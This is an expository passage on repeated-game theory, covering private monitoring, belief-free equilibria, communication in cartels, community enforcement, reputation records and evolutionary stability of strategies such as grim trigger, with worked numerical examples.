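- After a long run of good signals and then a bad one, it is about one half. Either this signal is an error, or the opponent received a false bad signal one period earlier and has already begun to punish. The two are about equally likely, and the player defects.

A player who has started to defect expects the opponent to have noticed, and so keeps defecting. The average payoff is about 0.92 and approaches 1 as errors become rarer and δ gets closer to 1/3.

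More patience makes cooperation harder to sustain here, because a patient player has too much to lose by starting a punishment on weak evidence. Patient players therefore have to act as if they were less patient. With δ = 0.99, they can play 100 separate games in rotation, so that a signal doesn't affect play until 100 periods later. The discount factor within each game is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the payoff in each game is about 0.90. If they have a public random draw, they can instead use it to discard the record and start again with probability 0.64 after each period, which keeps the payoff at 0.92.

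Sekiguchi's 1997 result applied only to some prisoner's dilemmas. Bhaskar and Obara extended it to all of them, and to more than two players. They also showed that players can reach lopsided payoffs, but only if errors are strongly correlated or if g is at least as large as l (with a mild condition on the errors). This result doesn't cover the running example with independent errors, because l is larger than g.

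### Punishers who do not mind punishing

Michele Piccione took a different approach, which Ely and Välimäki simplified in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999). Their players are willing to punish because they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the opponent has seen.

Each player is in either a cooperative state or a punishing state. A cooperative player who gets a bad signal switches to defecting with probability α, and a punishing player who gets a good signal switches back to cooperating with probability β. Let V_C be a player's average payoff when the opponent is about to cooperate, V_D the payoff when the opponent is about to defect, and Δ the difference V_C − V_D. A player facing a cooperative opponent is indifferent if

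V_C = (1−δ) + δ(V_C − fαΔ) = (1−δ)(1+g) + δ(V_C − qαΔ).

The middle expression is the payoff from cooperating and the last one the payoff from defecting, which gains g but raises the chance of a bad signal from f to q. A player facing a punishing opponent is indifferent if

V_D = −(1−δ)l + δ(V_D + (1−f)βΔ) = δ(V_D + (1−q)βΔ).

Here cooperating costs l now but is more likely to end the punishment. The solution is

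V_C = 1 − gf/(q−f) and V_D = l(1−q)/(q−f),

with α = (1−δ)g/(δ(q−f)Δ) and β = (1−δ)l/(δ(q−f)Δ).

This works even when signals are wrong one time in ten (f = 0.1 and q = 0.9). V_C is then 0.9375 and V_D is 0.125. At δ = 0.9, a player who sees a bad signal defects with probability 0.085, and a player who sees a good signal during a punishment cooperates with probability 0.17. For neither probability to exceed 1, δ must be at least 0.61.

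V_C equals the best payoff in the previous section for players who are always punished together after a public signal. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, report that V_C is the highest payoff any equilibrium of this kind can give in the prisoner's dilemma.

A player's payoff depends on the opponent's state and not on the player's own state, so every strategy is a best reply, including the prescribed one. Players therefore don't need to work out what the opponent has probably seen. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) calls an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the opponent's private history.

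The signals must be fairly accurate, because V_C has to exceed V_D. In the running example, if good and bad signals are equally reliable, they must be right more than 71% of the time. The previous section's signal, which missed half of all defections, would make V_D 1.25 and V_C only 0.875, so players would prefer to be punished.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

In the example above, each player can set the other's payoff anywhere between 0.125 and 0.9375 by choosing how to start. To reach lopsided payoffs outside this range, such as (1.2, 0.2), players vary which actions are optimal from one period to the next. Ely and Välimäki showed that patient players whose private signals are accurate enough can get any feasible, individually rational payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

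Ely and colleagues found that the prisoner's dilemma is exceptional, because in most other games belief-free equilibria do not yield a folk theorem, even when the noise vanishes. Hörner and Olszewski solved this problem in 2006 for almost perfect signals. They divide the game into blocks of periods and require players to be indifferent only at the start of each block, so ordinary incentives can operate within the block. Their folk theorem covers any number of players under the full-dimensionality condition described earlier.

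When signals are poor, players can pool many of them before they respond. Matsushima added review phases to Ely and Välimäki's strategies and obtained a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that are only slightly informative. Firms that meet in many markets can pool evidence across markets instead of over time. Iwasaki and colleagues show that if there are enough markets, firms earn more per market by responding jointly to the pattern of bad signals than by treating each market separately.

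Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the most general result for two players. The folk theorem holds for almost all signal probabilities if each player can receive enough different signals. The signals need not be accurate or independent, and the players don't need to communicate or use a public random draw. But Iwasaki and colleagues describe the strategies in a general folk theorem of this kind as excessively complicated and usable only by players with almost complete patience. The theorem shows what is possible, but it is little help in predicting what two firms or two people would do.

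There is also a question about whether indifferent players would do what these equilibria require. A player who gets nothing out of responding to a signal might well ignore it. *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) proposes as a principle that people do not act on private information that makes no difference to their preferences. The paper applies this to communication, where a speaker whose preferences do not depend on what they know can then convey nothing. Belief-free equilibria violate the same principle. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria satisfy it, because after the first period a player's signals change which action is best. Laboratory subjects do not behave like belief-free players either, since they punish more severely when signals are more accurate, while a larger q−f makes α smaller. (A later section explains why mutants can invade these equilibria.)

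### Telling each other

Players can also make private evidence public by reporting it. Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems with communication in 1998. Each player announces what they have seen, and everyone bases future play on the announcements. Heller explains in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017) that players can believe these reports because they have strict incentives to play as agreed and are exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

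In the running example, player 1's report about player 2 can change player 2's future payoff without changing player 1's own. Player 1 then has no reason to accuse player 2 falsely or cover up for them. If signals are wrong one time in ten and players report every period, each player gets 0.9375, because false alarms still lower their combined payoff. With three or more players, whatever a suspect loses can go to someone other than the reporter.

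Reporting works better when it is delayed. If players report only every five periods, and punish only when all five signals were bad, very patient players average about 0.9875. This is the gain from batching described earlier. Batching works well with private signals because players don't see their own records until the reports come out.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) shows that when players can send non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that all of them prefer to those of a one-shot equilibrium. The only requirement on the signals is that a player's deviations change the probabilities of what the others see.

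These results show that communication is sufficient for cooperation. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, identify conditions under which it is also necessary. They show that without communication, players can do no better than in a one-shot game where a mediator recommends actions and nobody gains more than a small amount ε by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. The size of ε depends on the players' patience and the quality of their signals. In the running example, a player who always defects gains 0.5 whenever both were supposed to cooperate, so if ε is 0.05, both players can cooperate at most 10% of the time without communication. Under the same conditions, players who talk can get close to full efficiency at the same δ.

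Their 2016 paper on secret price cuts gives an intuition for this. While firms charge the same prices, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly cuts its price sells more, but its sales no longer move with its rivals', so it cannot tell what sales figure it could report without arousing suspicion. Comparing the firms' reports therefore gives good evidence of cheating, even if each firm's own sales are poor evidence.

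### The Sugar Institute and other cartels

In a 2001 paper, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners between the world wars, using detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The Institute standardised business practices so that secret discounts would be easier to spot, but it did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, refiners discussed whether someone had cheated and explained actions of their own that others might mistake for cheating.

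As in the theory, the refiners pooled private evidence before anyone responded. But some refiners cheated, which nobody does in the equilibria above, and the others retaliated only mildly.

Cartels cannot always trust the sales figures their members report. *Information exchange in cartels* notes that in the lysine cartel, a Swiss consulting firm, AC-Treuhand, audited these figures. Auditing means the cartel does not have to make members indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but it also means that an outsider knows the cartel's secrets.

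### When a cartel gains by hiding sales

Some cartels have gone the other way and kept their members' figures from one another. One cartel in *Information exchange in cartels* replaced the exchange of individual sales figures with an exchange of totals. (With only two firms this would hide nothing, since each could subtract its own sales from the total. For that reason the Japanese competition authority refused to let the two producers of titanium sponge exchange even totals.)

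In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) study cartels in which each firm acts as a monopolist in its home market and stays out of the others' markets. They explain why secrecy can raise profits. Information about rivals helps a firm detect cheating, but it also helps the firm choose the best moment to cheat.

Suppose there are two such firms, and each home market yields a profit of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability each period. A firm that invades its rival's market takes that period's profit there, but a permanent price war then costs it an average of 1 per period. If it does not know the profit in advance, it expects to gain 1, so δ must be at least 0.5 to deter it. If shared data reveal the profit in advance, it will wait for a period in which the gain is 1.5, so δ must be at least 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the cartel survives only if the firms keep their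 figures private. Doing so does not make invasions harder to detect, because a firm can see from its own sales when someone has entered its home market.

The result depends on this arrangement. When firms compete for the same customers, as in secret price cutting, their own sales are ambiguous evidence of cheating, and they may need to share information. Still, MIT News points out that if collusion sometimes works better without sharing, this weakens a defence used by firms under investigation for price-fixing, which have argued that they shared too little information to have been colluding.

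Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner describe a Japanese bidding ring in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026). When the ring worried about defection, the designated winner did not tell the designated losers what it would bid. A loser who knows the bid can undercut it by a tiny amount and take the contract at nearly the same price. One who does not know it must bid much lower or risk cheating and still losing the contract. By calibrating a model to the ring's bids, Kawai and colleagues estimate that randomising the winning bid could raise profits by about 56%.

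### Strategies that do not depend on exact patience

Almost every remedy so far uses randomisation, and the probabilities usually have to match the discount factor exactly. In the belief-free equilibrium above, α = 0.085 and β = 0.17 make players indifferent between cooperating and defecting at δ = 0.9. If δ is 0.91, these responses are too strong, and always cooperating is strictly better whatever signals a player receives. Nobody then punishes, and cooperation fails. If δ is 0.89, always defecting is strictly better.

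Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria avoid this problem. A Blackwell equilibrium is a single set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every δ above some level. Players might want one because they are unsure how long the relationship will last, or because each player is a firm or government whose members differ in patience.

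Their main argument concerns a player who randomises between two actions, which must give the same total discounted payoff at every δ in some range. Two discounted sums can be equal throughout a range of δ only if their terms are equal in every period. The actions must therefore also give the same payoff in the current period, so a later reward can no longer make up for a lower payoff today.

**Perfect monitoring.** Grim trigger meets the requirement, since it works at every δ from 1/3 upwards. The requirement affects only punishers who have to randomise. In the earlier example, lowering a punisher's later payoff by 0.0101 per period exactly offset an immediate gain of 1 at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 0.98 it offsets only about half. Opponents who randomise can therefore mix only between actions that give them the same payoff within the period. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, this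 restriction raises the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player from 1/2 to 3/4. A folk theorem still holds with the higher minimum in place of the minmax payoff.

Under public monitoring, players' actions change the chances of different signals and so affect later play. In a Blackwell equilibrium without a public random draw, players can almost never randomise except by playing a one-shot equilibrium. This restriction can lower their payoffs when randomising would make the signals more informative. In one prisoner's dilemma, a bad signal has probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. Occasional defections by one player make the other's defections easier to detect, and raise the best symmetric payoff for patient players from 1 to about 1.04. This gain is not available in a Blackwell equilibrium. A folk theorem still holds if the signals distinguish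 the players' deviations well enough without randomisation.

Under private monitoring, if signals are independent and every signal can occur after any action, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. By Matsushima's argument, any other outcome requires a player to be indifferent at some point. But defecting always gives a strictly higher payoff in the current period, so a player cannot be indifferent over a range of δ, as a Blackwell equilibrium would require. This excludes both the belief-free equilibria and Sekiguchi's equilibrium, whose initial randomisation also depends on the exact value of δ.

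| What players see | When they can randomise | What survives in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's actions | Between actions that pay the same in the current period | Any feasible, individually rational payoffs |
| The same noisy signal | Almost never, except in a one-shot equilibrium | The same payoffs, if the signals distinguish deviations well enough |
| Separate, independent signals | Never | Permanent defection |

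The last result depends on the stage game as well as on the signals. Cavounidis and colleagues show this with a hawk-dove game, in which two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 1. Signals are private, independent and right nine times in ten. In odd periods both players play dove, although each would earn more by playing hawk. In even periods each plays hawk after a bad signal and, with probability 4/9, after a good one, so each plays hawk half the time overall. Hawk and dove then both give an expected 2.5 in the current period, so players are willing to follow their signals at any δ. A player who played hawk in the odd period almost always meets a hawk in the next one and can expect at most about 1.17 there, which is enough to deter patient players.

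## Punishment by third parties in large populations

In the games so far, the victim of a defection can punish the defector later. But a trader who meets a new customer every day may never see the same one again, so a customer the trader cheats may be unable to retaliate. Punishment then has to come from people the defection did not hurt. Merchants in medieval long-distance trade faced this problem, and buyers and sellers who meet online face it now.

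Suppose N players pair off at random in every period to play the running example. Each player sees what their partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in other matches.

### How one defection comes back to the defector

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori showed that a large population can cooperate even when players observe only their own matches. Players cooperate until they are in a match where somebody defects, and then they defect against everyone. In the next period, the original defector and the first victim both defect against new partners, who then start to defect too. The number of defectors roughly doubles each period until few cooperators remain for the original defector to exploit.

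With four players, the payoffs are easy to work out. After the first defection, two players defect in the next period. They meet each other with probability 1/3, and the situation repeats. Otherwise each meets a cooperator, and from then on all four defect. A player who starts defecting therefore earns 1.5 now and a total of 1/(1−δ/3) from the next period on. Cooperation holds if

1.5 + δ/(1−δ/3) ≤ 1/(1−δ),

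which requires δ of at least 0.54, compared with 1/3 for a fixed pair. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derive payoffs of this kind in closed form. For large populations, the average path of the spread gives a close approximation.

| Players | Lowest δ that deters a first defection | Fixed detection delay that would require the same δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 period |
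| 4 | 0.54 | 1.8 periods |
| 100 | 0.83 | 6 periods |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 9.4 periods |
| 1,000,000 | 0.945 | 19.5 periods |

The last column uses the earlier condition δ^L ≥ g/(1+g). Players in a larger population must be more patient to be deterred, because a defector can exploit strangers for longer before the defection spreads back to them. But the number of defectors doubles each period, so a population ten times as large adds only a little over three periods to the delay. Patient enough players are deterred in any finite population.

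### Why a victim might keep quiet

A player who has just seen the first defection may prefer to ignore it. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that this player knows almost everyone is still cooperating, and that defecting would speed up the collapse of cooperation. With 100 players and δ = 0.99, defecting against the next partner gains 0.5 but lowers later payoffs by about 0.59 by hastening the collapse. The player does better to cooperate, so the threat to defect isn't credible. In this example, contagion is an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.83 and 0.96.

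Kandori's solution was to assume a large l, so that a player who expects to meet defectors prefers to defect. The l required becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) shows how to make contagion credible for any g and l. After each period, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, which returns everyone to cooperation. Amnesties weaken the punishment, and so also weaken the victim's reason to delay it.

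In the example with δ = 0.99, an amnesty with probability 0.16 after each period makes the punishment matter only as much as it would at δ = 0.83. A player who has seen no defection is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. One who has seen a defection strictly prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when others are already spreading defection. Very patient players can replace the public draw for the amnesty by playing several separate games in rotation, as in Sekiguchi's equilibrium.

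Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's strategies, one mistaken defection eventually ends cooperation for everybody. Under Ellison's, cooperation recovers after every amnesty, and average payoffs stay close to 1 if each player has a small probability of defecting by mistake in each period.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

Contagion relies on punishers gaining when they defect. In an example from Pei, a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. A buyer who has met one low-effort seller gains nothing by distrusting the next, who is probably still choosing high effort. Contagion also lowers everyone's payoffs together, so it cannot support arrangements in which some players may defect while others must cooperate.

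Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed both limitations. They showed that patient players can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs if the full-dimensionality condition described earlier holds. The players need no names, records, conversation or public random draws.

The proof starts from the fact that the other players can always work out what a player did by pooling what they saw. For example, if three of four players cooperated and one of them met a defector, the fourth must have defected. A similar count works in any even-sized population with any number of actions.

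Players who cannot talk have to pool this information through their actions, using their choices in the game as a code. Sending messages this way lowers their payoffs, so they cannot discuss every period. They play for a long stretch, then choose one past period at random and exchange information about it. Nobody knows in advance which period it will be, so the check deters deviations in all of them. Most of the proof shows how to protect the players against a deviator who sends false messages.

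According to Deb and colleagues, merchant guilds, credit bureaus and online ratings are therefore hard to justify on efficiency grounds alone when a finite population is patient enough. However, the theorem fixes the population size before letting δ approach 1, and they note that a very large population needs a δ very close to 1. Players may also want institutions because these allow simpler and more robust arrangements.

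### Players who always defect

Ellison pointed out that one "crazy" player who always defects is enough to undermine contagion. This player starts the contagion immediately and restarts it after every amnesty. If each of 1,000 players has a 1% chance of being crazy, the chance that none of them is crazy is about 1 in 23,000. So even a player who has met only cooperators for a long time has to assume that defection is already spreading.

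Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, proved that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups if some players may never cooperate and the number of such players is smoothly distributed. Even if players can recognise each other, cooperation still fails in groups so large that (1−δ)√N grows without bound. At δ = 0.99, (1−δ)√N is 1 for a group of 10,000 and 10 for a group of a million. Communities could split into smaller groups, but they would lose some of the gains from trade.

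### Looking up a partner's past

In a model that Satoru Takahashi published in 2010, players in an infinite population see everything their current partner has done before. Takahashi found that these records can support full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. As in the belief-free equilibria described earlier, players are willing to punish a partner with a bad record because they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

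Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky (2021) studied populations in which players enter and leave and records are limited. Records that reflect the actions of both sides in each match can support a wide range of behaviour. Cooperation is harder to support when a player's record reflects only their own actions, because others cannot tell whether the player cheated or punished a cheat.

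Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study which patterns of behaviour can be sustained when a small fraction of the population is committed to fixed behaviour regardless of payoff. The other players are arbitrarily patient. Before each match, a player sees k actions drawn at random from the partner's past actions toward others, and bases their own action on how many were defections. The results apply in the limit as the committed fraction shrinks to zero.

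Takahashi's equilibria don't survive the addition of committed players, except when g = l. Players in those equilibria are indifferent between cooperating and defecting because a partner's record doesn't help predict how that partner will act now. Once some players are committed, a partner who has defected often is more likely to be a habitual defector, and so more likely to defect again. Defecting gains g against a cooperator and l against a defector. If these differ, the expected gain depends on the partner's record, and players can't be indifferent after every record.

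### Why g has to be below l

In Heller and Mohlin's model, a player who defects gains now but loses later, when future partners see the defection and some of them defect in response. The later loss is the same whoever the current partner is, so players defect against the partners from whom they gain most by defecting.

In the first example, l = 1, g = 0.5 and k = 2, and the committed players cooperate at random half the time. Only one stationary arrangement then supports full cooperation. In it, the other players cooperate with a partner who has no visible defections and defect against one who has two. If the partner has one visible defection, about 15% of them defect and the rest cooperate.

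We can check this by calculating how much a defection lowers the defector's future payoff. On average, two future observations will include the defection, and each leads the observer to defect with probability 0.147. A cooperator loses 1+l = 2 when a partner defects instead of cooperating, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.147 × 2 ≈ 0.59.

| Visible defections, out of 2 | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting | Best response |
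|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Either |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Defect |

The response to a single defection has to be mixed, with some players punishing it and others not. If nobody punished it, a player could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since few partners would see two defections. If everybody punished it, each defection would cause two more on average, and defection would spread. The share who punish also tends to correct itself, because players who punish a single defection earn more than those who don't when too few punish, and less when too many do.

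If l falls to 0.25 while g stays at 0.5, defecting gains 0.5 against a sure cooperator, 0.375 against someone who cooperates half the time and 0.25 against a sure defector. Anyone willing to defect against a partner with a bad record then has even more reason to defect against one with a clean record. Players with bad records would meet no more defection than anyone else, so a player who always defects would do best. Heller and Mohlin prove that permanent defection is then the only equilibrium, for any k, as long as some committed players behave differently from the rest.

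A high l discouraged cooperation in the laboratory games with fixed pairs, but it helps here because it makes players unwilling to cooperate with someone who has a bad record.

If players see only one past action, cooperation also requires g < 1, since a habitual defector can exploit the partners who overlook a single defection. With two or more observations, a habitual defector always has the worst possible record and earns nothing.

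Heller and Mohlin also prove a version of the result with ordinary discounting, in which players see their partner's most recent actions and can use any strategy. Full cooperation fails if g > l, although this version does not rule out partial cooperation in that case. Full cooperation is possible if g ≤ l, k is at least 2 and δ > l/(l+1), which is 0.5 when l = 1.

### What a record should contain

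Instead of seeing only the partner's own actions, observers may see what both sides did in a past match, or learn only that it ended in a conflict, with each side blaming the other. In both cases cooperation can survive if g < (l+1)/2, and fails if g is above that. At l = 0.25 the limit is 0.625, so the game with g = 0.5 can now support cooperation, which it could not when observers saw only the partner's actions.

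Conflict records help because defecting against a defector doesn't worsen a player's own record, since the match counts as a conflict either way. Suppose one conflict on a player's record provokes an average of h = 0.45 later defections.

- Against a sure cooperator, defecting gains 0.5 and costs 0.45 × 1.25, or about 0.56, so cooperating is better.
- Against someone who cooperates half the time, defecting gains 0.375. It creates an avoidable conflict only half the time, so it costs about 0.28, and defecting is better.

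But a conflict also marks the victim's record, so each defection provokes 2h further defections. If h is above 1/2, defections multiply until almost everyone defects. To deter defection against a cooperator, h(1+l) must be at least g. This is possible with h below 1/2 only if g < (l+1)/2. In a game with g = l = 3, h would have to be at least 3/4, and each defection would provoke at least 1.5 others.

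The limit is the same when observers see both sides' actions, which should clear the victim, but the reason is different. When g is above (l+1)/2, deterrence requires so much punishment that most players who defected against a cooperator are ordinary players punishing a bad record. Mutual defection is then a worse sign than defecting against a cooperator, because it usually involves a committed player. Observers therefore want to defect against a partner who took part in a mutual defection. But this punishes players for defecting against defectors, which removes their reason to do so.

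The best record omits some of this information. If observers see what a partner did only in matches where the opponent cooperated, cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Defecting against a defector isn't recorded, so players can do it freely, and neither is being the victim of a defection. Each defection then provokes only h others. Since h needs to be only slightly above g/(1+l), which is less than 1 in all these games, h can be kept below 1 and the defections die out.

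| What players see of a partner's past (k ≥ 2) | Condition for cooperation | l = 1, g = 0.5 | l = 0.25, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | g < l | Possible | Impossible |
| Whether each match ended in conflict | g < (l+1)/2 | Possible | Possible |
| Both sides' actions | g < (l+1)/2 | Possible | Possible |
| The partner's actions against cooperators | None | Possible | Possible |

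Permanent defection is also an equilibrium in every cell, so cooperation can be possible without being likely. Where cooperation is possible, Heller and Mohlin show that it also withstands small groups of mutants and small errors in what players see.

### Failures that nobody caused, and false records

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) study community enforcement when errors are common. A match succeeds with probability p if both players cooperate and always fails if either defects. Each player can see their partner's past successes and failures. The analysis covers only equilibria in which two partners never both defect when mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium of their match.

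The best such equilibrium is a tolerant form of contagion. After a failure, a player becomes a permanent defector with some probability, and cooperators defect against permanent defectors. Players leave the population at random, and newcomers start as cooperators. Innocent players who meet a defector get a failure on their record, so defection spreads to them too.

With g = 0.5, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formula gives the following payoffs for long-lived players. The last column applies the earlier formula for public signals to two players who always meet each other.

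| Chance that an honest match succeeds | Players who are still cooperators | Average payoff in the community | Average payoff in a fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 83% | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| below 0.89 | none | 0 | 0.94 or less |

Communities lose more than fixed pairs do from noise and from a higher temptation to defect, g. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings where this temptation is small, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job.

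Players may also tamper with their records by adding or removing signals. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2025) shows that sufficiently long-lived players then almost never cooperate. Players with intermediate lifespans may still cooperate, depending on whether they can add signals or only erase them and on whether cooperation is more attractive when the partner cooperates.

### Passing word through a network

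In a village or a trade, people often see what their neighbours do and hear about everyone else. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) models this as a network in which players see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours. Unlike in the random-matching games, the players stay the same throughout. After a player deviates, the neighbours pass on the deviator's name, and the players then punish the deviator and reward the punishers, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme.

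The reward creates a new temptation, since a player might accuse an innocent neighbour in order to collect it. Benso shows that patient players can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs, whatever the game, if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. (The result also needs full dimensionality, and it assumes that no more than one player deviates at a time.)

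Three players in a line, A–B–C, fail this test because C hears about A only through B and cannot check whether B is lying. In a ring, news reaches every player from both directions. Each message carries a random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. If the sender lies, a neighbour who knows this sends the number around the other side of the ring. A player who receives the same number from both directions knows not to believe the original message.

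Through this checking, everyone learns the truth within 1 + (m−3)(2m−3) periods, where m is the number of players in the longest loop. This bound is 6 periods for a ring of four players and 120 for a ring of ten. Under the earlier condition for delayed detection, a lag of 120 periods would require δ of about 0.991 in the running example.

### What strangers do in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared fixed pairs with random rematching in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game continued with probability 0.9, the payoffs corresponded to g = l = 1, and the rematched groups had 6 or 14 members. Contagious punishment could have supported cooperation at these values. Fixed pairs cooperated more as they gained experience, but the rematched groups moved towards defection, even when subjects received some information about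 their partner's past play.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation with groups of four, a continuation probability of 0.95 and payoffs equivalent to g = l = 1/3. Subjects cooperated in more than half of their choices although they were anonymous and changed partners at random. Cooperation rose when they could see what each identified member of the group had done, but not when they saw the same actions without knowing whose they were. It also rose when subjects could pay to punish their current partner. Subjects tended to avoid the indefinite defection against everyone that contagion requires. The smaller groups, longer games and weaker temptation all favour cooperation, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

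Heller and Mohlin argue that contagion and belief-free play both fit laboratory behaviour poorly, and they compare their own predictions with earlier experiments. In games where g = l and closely related games, subjects who saw three to six of a partner's past actions typically cooperated 50% to 75% of the time, and they cooperated more when they saw more actions. They also defected more often when they saw more defections by their partner, as Heller and Mohlin's theory predicts.

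Heller and Mohlin found only one experiment in which g differed from l, with g = 0.8 and l = 0.4. Cooperation averaged only 30% to 50%, although subjects saw ten of their partner's past actions and what the partner had known when choosing each one. This fits the prediction that cooperation is harder when g > l, but the comparison is between separate experiments. Heller and Mohlin knew of no experiments in which subjects saw conflicts or both sides' actions, so the limit g < (l+1)/2 was still untested.

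## Invasion by mutant strategies in repeated games

In Heller and Mohlin's model, a small group of committed players kept the same behaviour whatever it earned. In evolutionary game theory, every group grows or shrinks with its payoff, and nobody has to reason about equilibrium. Each individual plays a strategy against randomly drawn opponents, and those who earn more pass their strategy on more often, either to offspring or to others who imitate them. Researchers call the common strategy the incumbent and study whether a rare mutant strategy can spread.

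Write U(s, t) for the discounted average payoff of strategy s against strategy t. If mutants playing t make up a share ε of a population that otherwise plays s, incumbents earn more than mutants when

(1−ε)U(s, s) + εU(s, t) > (1−ε)U(t, s) + εU(t, t).

Let U(s, t) be the payoff to strategy s against strategy t. When the mutants' share ε is very small, almost all opponents are incumbents, so an incumbent strategy s can resist a mutant t only if U(s, s) is at least U(t, s). If those payoffs are equal, the rare meetings with mutants determine which strategy earns more, so U(s, t) must exceed U(t, t). John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this standard in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it meets the standard against every possible mutant. It is neutrally stable if no rare mutant earns more, though some may earn the same.

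The requirement U(s, s) ≥ U(t, s) is the deterrence inequality with a mutant in the deviator's place. The mutant gains and loses exactly what a deviator would, even though it does not decide to defect. If the incumbents play grim trigger and the mutants always defect, the requirement becomes 1 ≥ (1−δ)(1+g), or the familiar g ≤ δ/(1−δ).

### Conditional cooperators against defectors

With δ = 0.9, three simple strategies earn the following discounted averages in the running example. Each cell gives the row strategy's payoff.

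| | Against grim trigger | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose a share ε of a grim-trigger population always defects. Grim players then average 1 − 1.1ε and defectors average 0.15(1 − ε), so grim players do better as long as defectors are less than about 89.5% of the population. Grim trigger therefore takes over a population of defectors once its share exceeds about 10.5%. This is the same threshold as in the earlier case of a player guessing whether a stranger would cooperate, and it falls to about 1% at δ = 0.99.

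A single grim player among defectors still does worse than they do, because it loses 1 in the first period of every match. Grim players can overcome this disadvantage if they tend to meet each other. When a tenth of their matches are against other grim players, they average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, slightly more than the 0 that defectors earn.

Tit-for-tat earns the same as grim trigger in this table, and it made the evolutionary argument famous. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the computer tournaments in which Robert Axelrod pitted submitted strategies against one another. Tit-for-tat beat 14 other strategies in games of 200 moves, then won again in a field of 62. Axelrod concluded that reciprocal cooperation was likely to evolve wherever individuals met repeatedly, and that it would resist defectors once established.

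### Cooperators who never punish

The table also shows a weakness in that conclusion. In a population of grim players, a mutant who always cooperates earns 1, the same as the incumbents. Grim trigger is therefore not evolutionarily stable, and selection does not remove the mutant. Its share rises and falls by chance, a process biologists call drift.

Defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play grim, a rare defector earns 0.15(1−y) + 1.5y. This exceeds the cooperators' payoff of 1 when y is above about 63%.

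The outcome depends on how many grim players are left. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Solving this equation for these three strategies gives the following.

| Unconditional cooperators when a few defectors arrive | Peak share of defectors | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
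| 60% | they die out at once | almost unchanged |
| 80% | about 18% | 69% grim trigger, 31% always cooperate |
| 90% | about 66% | 99% grim trigger, 1% always cooperate |
| 95% | 100% | everyone defects |

Between 63% and about 94%, defectors multiply at the expense of the unconditional cooperators until too few cooperators remain, and then the grim players drive the defectors out. This leaves the population better protected than before. Defectors take over permanently only above about 94%.

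A mutant can reach that share by drift, but it seldom does. When payoffs are equal, a mutant's expected share stays constant, so a single mutant in a population of N reaches a share x before dying out with probability 1/(xN). For 94% in a population of 512, the chance is about 1 in 480. A small, steady inflow of defectors lowers this chance, because they hurt unconditional cooperators more than they hurt grim players. If 1% of the population always defects, grim players earn 0.009 more per period than unconditional cooperators.

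### Two mutants at once

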